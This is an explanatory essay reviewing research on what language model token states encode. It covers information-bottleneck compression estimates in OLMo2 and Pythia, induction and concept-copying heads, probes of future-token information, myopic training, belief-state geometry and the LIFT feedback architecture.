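In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues looked for the two phases in language models. Binning each of the several thousand numbers in a token state separately would need too much memory, and clustering every layer at every checkpoint would be slow, so they used an estimator from Conklin's earlier work that groups states by direction.

The estimator rescales every token state to length 1 and picks 100 random reference points on the unit sphere. For each state, it computes the cosine with every reference point, divides the cosines by a constant called the temperature, and applies softmax to get 100 weights that sum to one. Reference points closer in direction to the state get more weight. Averaging these weights over all states in a layer gives a distribution whose entropy is H(Z), where Z stands for the states.

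The researchers then repeat the averaging for only those states that share a label, such as the token "dogs", which gives H(Z|X = dogs). The estimated information about the input is

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X = x)

If states for different tokens point in different directions, each token's average is concentrated on fewer reference points than the overall average, and the estimate is high. Using the next token as the label instead gives I(Y;Z). The entropies are divided by log 100 to keep them between 0 and 1, and averaged over all layers.

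For example, suppose the estimator uses two reference points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a temperature of 0.5. Suppose also that the states for "dogs" and "cats" are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and that the two words are equally common. The estimator assigns about 98% of the weight for "dogs" to the first point and about 98% of the weight for "cats" to the second. The estimate is 0.87 bits before the division by a logarithm.

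Now suppose a layer adds the same vector, (10, 0), to both states. The states become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point in nearly the same direction. "Dogs" now gives about 60% of its weight to the first point and "cats" about 40%, so the estimate drops to 0.03 bits. Subtracting (10, 0) would undo the change, so the layer has lost no information.

With 100 reference points, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per layer. The highest value any of the open models reached for the current token was 0.15 on the normalized scale, or about 1 bit. Identifying one of 100,000 equally likely tokens takes almost 17 bits. The estimator therefore detects only broad differences in direction between groups of states.

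### Two phases in OLMo2

Conklin and colleagues applied the estimator to training checkpoints from three OLMo2 models, using 10,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens. The input label X was the current token, either alone or with the one, two or three tokens before it. The output label Y was a sequence of the same length from the text that follows.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output rose early in training. With single-token labels, information about the input then fell slowly while information about the output held steady. This change came roughly when the next-token loss began to level off, which resembles Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account. The same pattern appeared with half as many reference points and on two other collections of text.

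The 32-billion-parameter model also went through both phases. The 1-billion-parameter model completed only the first; its estimates then fluctuated and drifted away from what the paper treats as optimal compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress a given amount of data.

Their results for Pythia fit this explanation only if the amount of training matters as much as size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model followed the two-phase pattern, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2. The researchers consider the larger Pythia undertrained, and think the smaller one may compress better than the smallest OLMo2 because it had less data to compress. This is plausible, but two Pythia models and three OLMo2 models are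 too few to separate the effects of size, data and training method.

When the labels were three or four tokens long, information about the output fell along with information about the input. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the two are hard to separate here because the preceding and following text come from the same language. The drop in output information may also be an artifact of the estimator. The model's loss was still falling slightly, so its final states must have supported slightly better next-token predictions even as the estimated information about the following tokens declined.

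### The line used as the bound

*Learning is Forgetting* reports that large models approach the information bottleneck bound, but it never computes the bound for them. Finding the true information curve means finding the best possible summary of language for every level of detail. The researchers managed a numerical calculation for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, but beyond that it began to fail. They instead assumed that the bound is the straight line

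I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z)

and measured how close a model is to it by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which they call optimality.

The paper justifies the line with the data processing inequality. If a state gets all its information about the output through X, it cannot have more information about the output than about X. That condition holds when X is the whole context. But the paper's appendix on estimation shows that X covers at most four tokens, while the state comes from a model that has read the entire text up to that point.

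The toy language from the first section shows how this breaks the inequality. In the four sentences about cats and dogs, the current token at "then" is always the same, so I(X;Z) is 0 bits when X is that token. A good model's state there identifies which of "purrs", "purr", "barks" and "bark" comes next, so I(Y;Z) is 2 bits. If X also includes the previous word, "sleep" or "sleeps", I(X;Z) can reach 1 bit, which makes the ratio of I(Y;Z) to I(X;Z) 2. The ratio falls to 1 only when X includes the subject as well.

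So the line is not an upper limit for these measurements, and some of the paper's estimates with four-token labels cross it. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise from too few examples. That may be right, but exact values could also cross it.

Even if X were the whole context, the line would generally be too high. In the four-context example, no summary can have a ratio above 0.64. A ratio close to 1 for a language model would therefore not show that it had discarded irrelevant detail. With single-token labels, the state could contain information about the next token from earlier parts of the text.

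Rare labels also push the ratio towards 1. If every three-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each input label and each output label would belong to a single state. The average entropy of the states given their labels would then be the same for input and output labels, so I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) would be equal and the ratio would be exactly 1, even for an untrained network.

The real sample contains repeated sequences, and Conklin and colleagues report that their estimates for up to three tokens become stable with about 5,000 texts. The ratio also changes during training, which rare labels alone cannot explain. But longer labels are rarer, and they find that models lie closer to the line as labels get longer. They interpret this as better compression of contextual information, though at least part of it may come from how the ratio is calculated.

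#### What an average over layers hides

Averaging over layers makes it harder to say what changed during training. Suppose the lower half of a model's layers have 0.2 units of information about the input and 0.1 about the output, and the upper half have 0.1 about the input and 0.2 about the output. Both averages are 0.15, so the ratio of output information to input information is 1, although it is 0.5 in the lower layers and 2 in the upper ones.

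If training then moves the changeover from halfway up the network to a quarter of the way up, the average for the input falls to 0.125 and the average for the output rises to 0.175. The model would have started to represent the output in earlier layers, which is closer to nostalgebraist's predictive space, but on the paper's graph it would look as if it had compressed its input. Separate curves for each layer would distinguish this from a loss of input information throughout the network.

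Even a uniform decline would concern token states, so the layer state may have lost nothing.

### Compression and benchmark scores in 47 models

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models from six families at the end of training. They measured each model's states on the same web texts and related the results to its average score on six benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, expert knowledge and instruction following. They used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures.

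| Measure | Correlation with the average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| Ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The last measure uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters preferred. It estimates how well the directions of a model's states separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and it tracked the scores more closely than the ratio did.

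A correlation of 0.52 means that the ratio accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' ranks. That is substantial for a measure computed from ordinary web text, without any benchmark questions. But the correlation with instruction following alone was only 0.07.

These results don't show that compression makes a model better. Models that score well may differ in other ways, such as having more or cleaner training data, and those differences could also change the directions of their states. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that control for the number of parameters, but not for data or training method. Models from the same family often share both, so the 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent comparisons.

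The labels also vary between models because each model's tokenizer divides the text differently. "The current token" can be a whole word for one model and part of a word for another, so a difference in I(X;Z) between models may partly reflect the tokenizer.

Testing for a causal effect would require changing compression while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Goldfeld and colleagues came close to such a test with their small classifier, and the version that did not compress did slightly better. That result may not carry over to language models, but it shows why a correlation across finished models is not enough to establish causation. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but leave testing this to future work.

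### How a model can be both compressed and lossless

Conklin and colleagues describe trained language models as lossy compressions of their data, while Nikolaou and colleagues proved that such models almost surely lose no information about the prompt. Both claims can be true of the same model because they use different standards for when two states count as the same.

In the injectivity theorem, two states are the same only if every number in them is identical. By this standard, the tanh unit with the large weight still has 2 bits, because 0.964 and 0.999 are different numbers. Differences that barely change a state's direction have little effect on the soft-entropy estimate, so training can lower the estimated information by bringing the states for many contexts closer together, without making any two identical.

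*Learning is Forgetting* uses "optimally compressed" to describe the coarse geometry of the states, measured against an assumed line, whereas "lossless" describes their exact identity. The estimate can therefore fall without contradicting the theorem, and the fall can still be meaningful. If training makes the directions of states depend less on the current token but just as much on the next one, the model has changed how it organizes its states.

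How much this matters for the model's predictions depends on which differences the later layers can detect. Goldfeld and colleagues chose a noise level that their networks could tolerate, so their estimates ignored only differences that the networks could not reliably use. Conklin and colleagues set the temperature with a formula based on the number of reference points and the size of the states, to make models of different widths comparable. The formula does not account for how precisely a particular model distinguishes its own states, so two states that are almost the same by the estimator's measure may still lead to different predictions if a later layer amplifies the small difference.

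## What later layers and positions use

Copying is a good test of which details later layers and positions use, because a model can't repeat a word exactly unless it can still retrieve which word it was.

In a comment under *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist had no idea how GPT-2 had copied "plasma" correctly. By the late layers, the state at each position has supposedly become a guess about the next token. If the model predicts a token badly, the late state at the previous position is a poor record of that token, and the late state at the token's own position is already a guess about the one after it. No late state would then record which token was really there.

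### Induction heads step by step

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, study a mechanism that can do this. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's logit. It depends on another head in a lower layer. In nostalgebraist's example, the text contains "when people say plasma" and later "when people say":

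1. In a lower layer, a previous-token head at the first "plasma" attends one position back and adds a record of "say" to the state. The state now records both its own token and the one before.
2. At the second "say", the induction head compares the current token with the preceding-token record at every earlier position. The first "plasma" matches, because "say" came before it.
3. The head gives most of its attention to that position, extracts the token's identity, and writes it into the stream at the second "say" in a form that raises the logit of "plasma".

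The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also saw evidence of a variant in GPT-2, where the lower head copies the position of the earlier "say" instead, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

In models with more than one layer, these heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified task and architecture, training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that 3 of them account for the head's emergence.

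Removing induction heads shows that models rely on them. When Olsson and colleagues removed them from small models without feed-forward blocks, the models lost almost all of the benefit from earlier text. The researchers had no such test for their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to models with up to 3 billion parameters, using artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

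An attention head reads a state by multiplying it by a matrix, so it can copy a token only if the state at that layer still encodes the token's identity in a linearly readable form. Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies tokens literally in layer 21 of a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. At least some states in that model therefore still encode their input tokens in this form halfway through the network.

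### Directions that the unembedding hardly reads

The state at the first "plasma" also has to predict the comma that follows. It can do both if it stores the word in a direction that barely affects the logits. Suppose a state has three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the logits of two tokens are

comma = h₁

plasma = h₂ + 0.01 h₃

Suppose the state at the first "plasma" is (5, 0, 8), where the 8 records the word just read. The logits are 5 for the comma and 0.08 for "plasma". Ignoring the final rescaling, the logit lens gives the comma more than 99% of the probability. An induction head at the second "say" can read h₃ from the first "plasma" and add it to h₂. If 90% of the head's attention goes to the first "plasma", this adds 7.2 to the logit of "plasma". So h₃ can determine the prediction at a later position even though it hardly affects the prediction at its own.

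A reader of *interpreting GPT* suggested that the states might retain the input in this way and proposed training a linear map to recover it. Nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-2 had unused directions for this, since it already has to represent 50,257 tokens with 1,600 numbers.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) examines the directions that affect the logits least. Signals in these directions are necessary for attention sinks. The loss stayed low when large parts of the directions that the unembedding uses were suppressed, as long as those signals remained. So models use directions that the logit lens is likely to miss. But the paper connects these directions to attention sinks, not to word identity, so it shows that this kind of storage is possible but doesn't show that "plasma" is stored there.

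### Why a copy can appear late

Induction explains how GPT-2 could retrieve "plasma", but it needs only two layers, so it doesn't explain why the word ranked low until the last few of GPT-2's 48 layers.

The location of the heads may be part of the answer. The literal copying head that Olsson and colleagues describe is about halfway up its network, and in nostalgebraist's other repeating text, the repetition became visible only in the upper half of GPT-2. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, heads that copy single tokens were scattered through the layers but were more common in the late ones.

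Alternatively, an earlier head may have copied "plasma" too weakly or in a direction that the logit lens does not decode, and the last layers may have amplified it. The lens can't distinguish this from a copy made in the last layers, but removing heads one at a time on that prompt could.

### Copying a word's meaning

A model can't translate "pommes de terre" into "potatoes" by copying token by token, so Feucht, Todd and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words. They wrote prompts with random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeated the random tokens and "w". In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy.

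They took one head's output from just before the second "w" in the first version, inserted it at the same place in the second version, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" alone, so one that also raises the probability of "ax" probably carries the whole word.

These concept heads were mostly in the lower-middle layers and overlapped little with the token-copying heads. They attend to the last token of a word, where the same group's 2024 study found that individual tokens become hard to decode. Later positions therefore use the word-level representation that seems to replace those tokens.

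Feucht and colleagues tested what each kind of head does by replacing the outputs of selected heads with their averages over other text. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 7B became worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy exactly. Without the token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy random tokens. It could copy ordinary English words with either set removed. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, while the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

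With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form. The concept heads alone thus behave like a lossy summary of the text, preserving its meaning but not its exact wording. The intact model can use the summary and the exact tokens in parallel.

This supports a third description of the middle layers, in which they hold concepts that are neither input tokens nor guesses about the next token. The words that the Jacobian lens found in Claude also support this description. Feucht and colleagues report that the concept heads' outputs do not depend on the word's language, and cite earlier work by Wendler and others that also suggests language-independent concepts. They note that Schut and colleagues found a possible bias towards English in some tasks.

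#### Separate spaces for meaning and spelling

If a state contains both a word's meaning and its spelling, it should be possible to separate the two. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) separated them in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* using the weights of attention heads. The product of a head's value and output matrices determines what the head extracts from a state. They summed these products for the 80 best concept heads of Llama 2 7B and applied the resulting matrix to the states of single words.

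They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, counting an answer as correct if the result was closer to the right word's state than to that of any other word in the task. Accuracy was 80% with the concept matrix and 47% with the raw states, according to the abstract. A matrix built from token heads did better on spelling changes such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Keeping only 256 of each matrix's 4,096 directions did not reduce accuracy, so a small part of the state is enough for these analogies.

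The results show that meaning and spelling are partly separable, but not that the model solves analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. The matrices worked less well on some simple tasks, including present participles.

The 80 heads came from different layers, yet their sum worked on states from a single layer. The paper suggests that representations in the middle layers may be interchangeable, citing work by Lad and colleagues. This fits Belrose and colleagues' finding that deleting any one layer of Pythia except the first barely raised its loss. But as long as the format stays stable, we would expect interchangeable layers whether the model gradually gathers facts about concepts or gradually improves a guess. Tests that delete or swap layers therefore do little to distinguish the two descriptions.

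### What one state reveals about later tokens

A token state might also contain predictions for tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next two tokens are "New" and "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether the state at "in" already reveals "York".

They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and tested 1,000 positions where it had predicted the next token correctly. Two of their methods trained linear maps to predict later tokens from a single state. The other two inserted the state into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. One used an ordinary phrase as the prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the other used a series of ten vectors trained to bring out information about later tokens.

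The trained prompt worked best, recovering the model's prediction for the token after next more than 48% of the time with states from layer 14. A bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it, reached 20.1%. At layer 14, the linear maps were right about a quarter of the time for most kinds of token, only a little better than the baseline. Accuracy for the next token itself peaked at the last layer.

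The 48% overstates how much the state alone reveals, because the prompt methods also gave the model the correct tokens in between. To recover "York", the model received both the state from "in" and the word "New". The bigram baseline shows how well a simple model predicts from one preceding token, but GPT-J with a trained prompt might do better than that even without the inserted state. A control with an unrelated state would have measured how well GPT-J predicts from the prompt and the intervening tokens alone.

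The method was also much more accurate when the text was predictable. It was right 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when confidence was above 90%. The results show that a middle-layer state can help predict later tokens, but not why the information is there, because the same facts about the context can help predict both the next token and the ones after it.

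### Deliberate storage or a by-product

Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which blocks the backward training signal between positions. They wanted to distinguish pre-caching, where a model stores information specifically for later positions, from breadcrumbs, where the information that later positions use is a by-product. Myopic models can still read earlier states, but they do not learn to store information for later positions.

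In their synthetic task, each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, and has to output

yₙ = xₙ, if zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if zₙ = 1

The sine of 10xₙ is useless for the output at position n, but if every position computes its own sine in advance, later positions only have to add up ten numbers. With the switch on 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer had an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic one and 1.26 for always answering zero.

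Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine at its own position in the first layer. The final states also kept many of the original inputs in other directions, and only the output matrix removed them. Like the digit classifier of Kolchinsky and colleagues, the model predicted well without discarding inputs that were no longer needed.

For natural language, the researchers trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on text sequences of 64 tokens:

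| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model got from earlier positions, so most of what later positions used was available without any training to prepare it.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model that took its states at earlier positions from the trained ordinary model and was optimized only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model lost very little accuracy at the current position by helping later ones. The myopic model was better than the ordinary one at the beginning of a text but fell behind as the text grew longer. Results from 64-token sequences may therefore understate the value of preparation.

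The experiments on the larger Pythia models, where the gap was bigger, started from ordinary trained checkpoints instead of random weights. The gap at 2.8 billion parameters could therefore partly reflect the difficulty of retraining a model that already relied on preparation. That would still suggest that the original model had learned to prepare, but the size of the effect is hard to compare with the GPT-2 result.

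The task also affects how far ahead a model's states are informative. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's activations from before the output layer into discrete codes and estimates how much information these codes have about later tokens. The information fell steadily with distance on text generated from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high on longer path-finding problems, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

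The paper interprets this as planning. But the prompt of a path-finding problem may largely determine the answer, so a good record of the prompt would also have high mutual information with the later steps. To show that the model had worked out the path in advance, one would have to change the supposed plan and check whether the output changes to match.

### Belief states

When a process with hidden states generates text, the summary needed to predict the whole continuation is the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

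Suppose a process has two hidden states and produces either a or b at each step. The probability of a is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. After each token, the process switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with no preference and sees a should give state 1 a probability of 0.9. Allowing for a possible switch, this becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the probability that the next token is a is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.76. After that token, again allowing for a switch, the probability of state 1 rises to 0.88 if the token was a and falls to 0.37 if it was b.

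*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests whether transformers trained on the tokens of such a process represent these beliefs. One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states. Their probabilities sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. A linear projection of the model's final states onto a plane reproduced this fractal closely, and more closely when the loss was lower.

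A complicated pattern like this is unlikely to match by accident. But in some processes, including the two-state example above, each belief gives a different next-token distribution, so a model that only predicts the next token has to distinguish the beliefs anyway. A stronger test needs beliefs that give the same next-token distribution but different distributions over later tokens. The toy language has such beliefs, since sentences starting with "The cats" and "The dogs" both continue with "sleep" but end differently.

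*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the test to text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered the text along internal directions of a language model to give it a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring, then trained a student model on it. Using 4,000 documents, they fitted a linear map from the student's internal states to the beliefs of an ideal observer, and they tested the map on 1,000 other documents. It recovered a noisier version of the ideal beliefs.

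A control model without this training recovered the beliefs poorly, although it could predict the current hidden state better than chance because ordinary text contains similar features. A second control, whose training included the eight states just as often, also estimated the state fairly well after many tokens, when the ideal observer is nearly certain and the ring no longer matters. The evidence for belief tracking is therefore strongest shortly after the hidden state changes, when the observer has to combine new evidence with knowledge of the order of the states.

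A belief state summarizes the input and determines the predictions, so it fits both the view that transformers compress their input and the view that they predict their output. If a model separates beliefs that imply the same next-token probabilities, its state contains more than it needs to predict the next token. However, recovering beliefs with a linear map does not show that the model discards everything else about the text.

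### Late results that early layers cannot use

Later positions can use only some of what a model computes at earlier ones. Attention in each layer reads only the output of the layer below, so a result that first appears in layer 30 at one position is available to layer 31 at later positions, but not to their layer 5. When a model generates text, its late layers can influence the early layers at the next position only through the token it outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most about 17 bits.

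*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes evidence that this limit matters. When a question requires two steps, a model sometimes completes the first too late for the remaining layers to do the second. Biran and colleagues, whom the paper cites, corrected up to 66% of such failures by moving the state from a later layer back to an earlier one.

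The paper's own design, LIFT, gives the model a wider channel by feeding the first layer each new token along with the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely tokens from the previous prediction. For most of training, a separate, already trained model supplies these probabilities so that all positions can still train in parallel. When generating text, LIFT uses its own predictions.

The first test of LIFT gave the model an ordering of five objects and a series of rearrangements, and the model had to output the final ordering. A two-layer transformer solved series of up to six steps but was at chance from twelve steps onwards, even with eight times the usual training. LIFT solved all twelve-step series, although the model that supplied its training probabilities got only 3% of them right. LIFT failed on series longer than those in its training, unless the supplying model was itself recurrent.

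The gains on ordinary text were smaller. The table gives perplexity, where lower values are better:

| Model | 135 million parameters | 350 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 30.65 | 23.82 | 18.81 |
| LIFT with feedback switched off | 32.44 | 24.96 | 19.62 |
| Ordinary, trained to imitate the supplying model | 31.77 | 24.52 | 19.40 |
| Ordinary, same number of training tokens | 32.43 | 25.15 | 19.79 |
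| Ordinary, same amount of computation | 31.04 | 24.32 | 19.17 |

At 1 billion parameters, feedback saved about 0.07 bits per token compared with an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens, and about 0.03 bits compared with one trained with the same computation. Tirosh and colleagues trained the two larger sizes only once each, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Switching the feedback off removed most of the gain, which suggests the feedback channel itself helps, not just the extra training signal.

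The ordinary models could already attend to every earlier position, so the improvement suggests that their early layers lack useful information that late layers have computed. LIFT passes this information back as a distribution over the next token, the format that nostalgebraist thought the whole network used. By then the model has already received the token being predicted, but the distribution still helps it predict the tokens that follow. Tirosh and colleagues attribute this partly to how the distribution ranks alternative tokens and partly to how much it reveals about the context that produced it.
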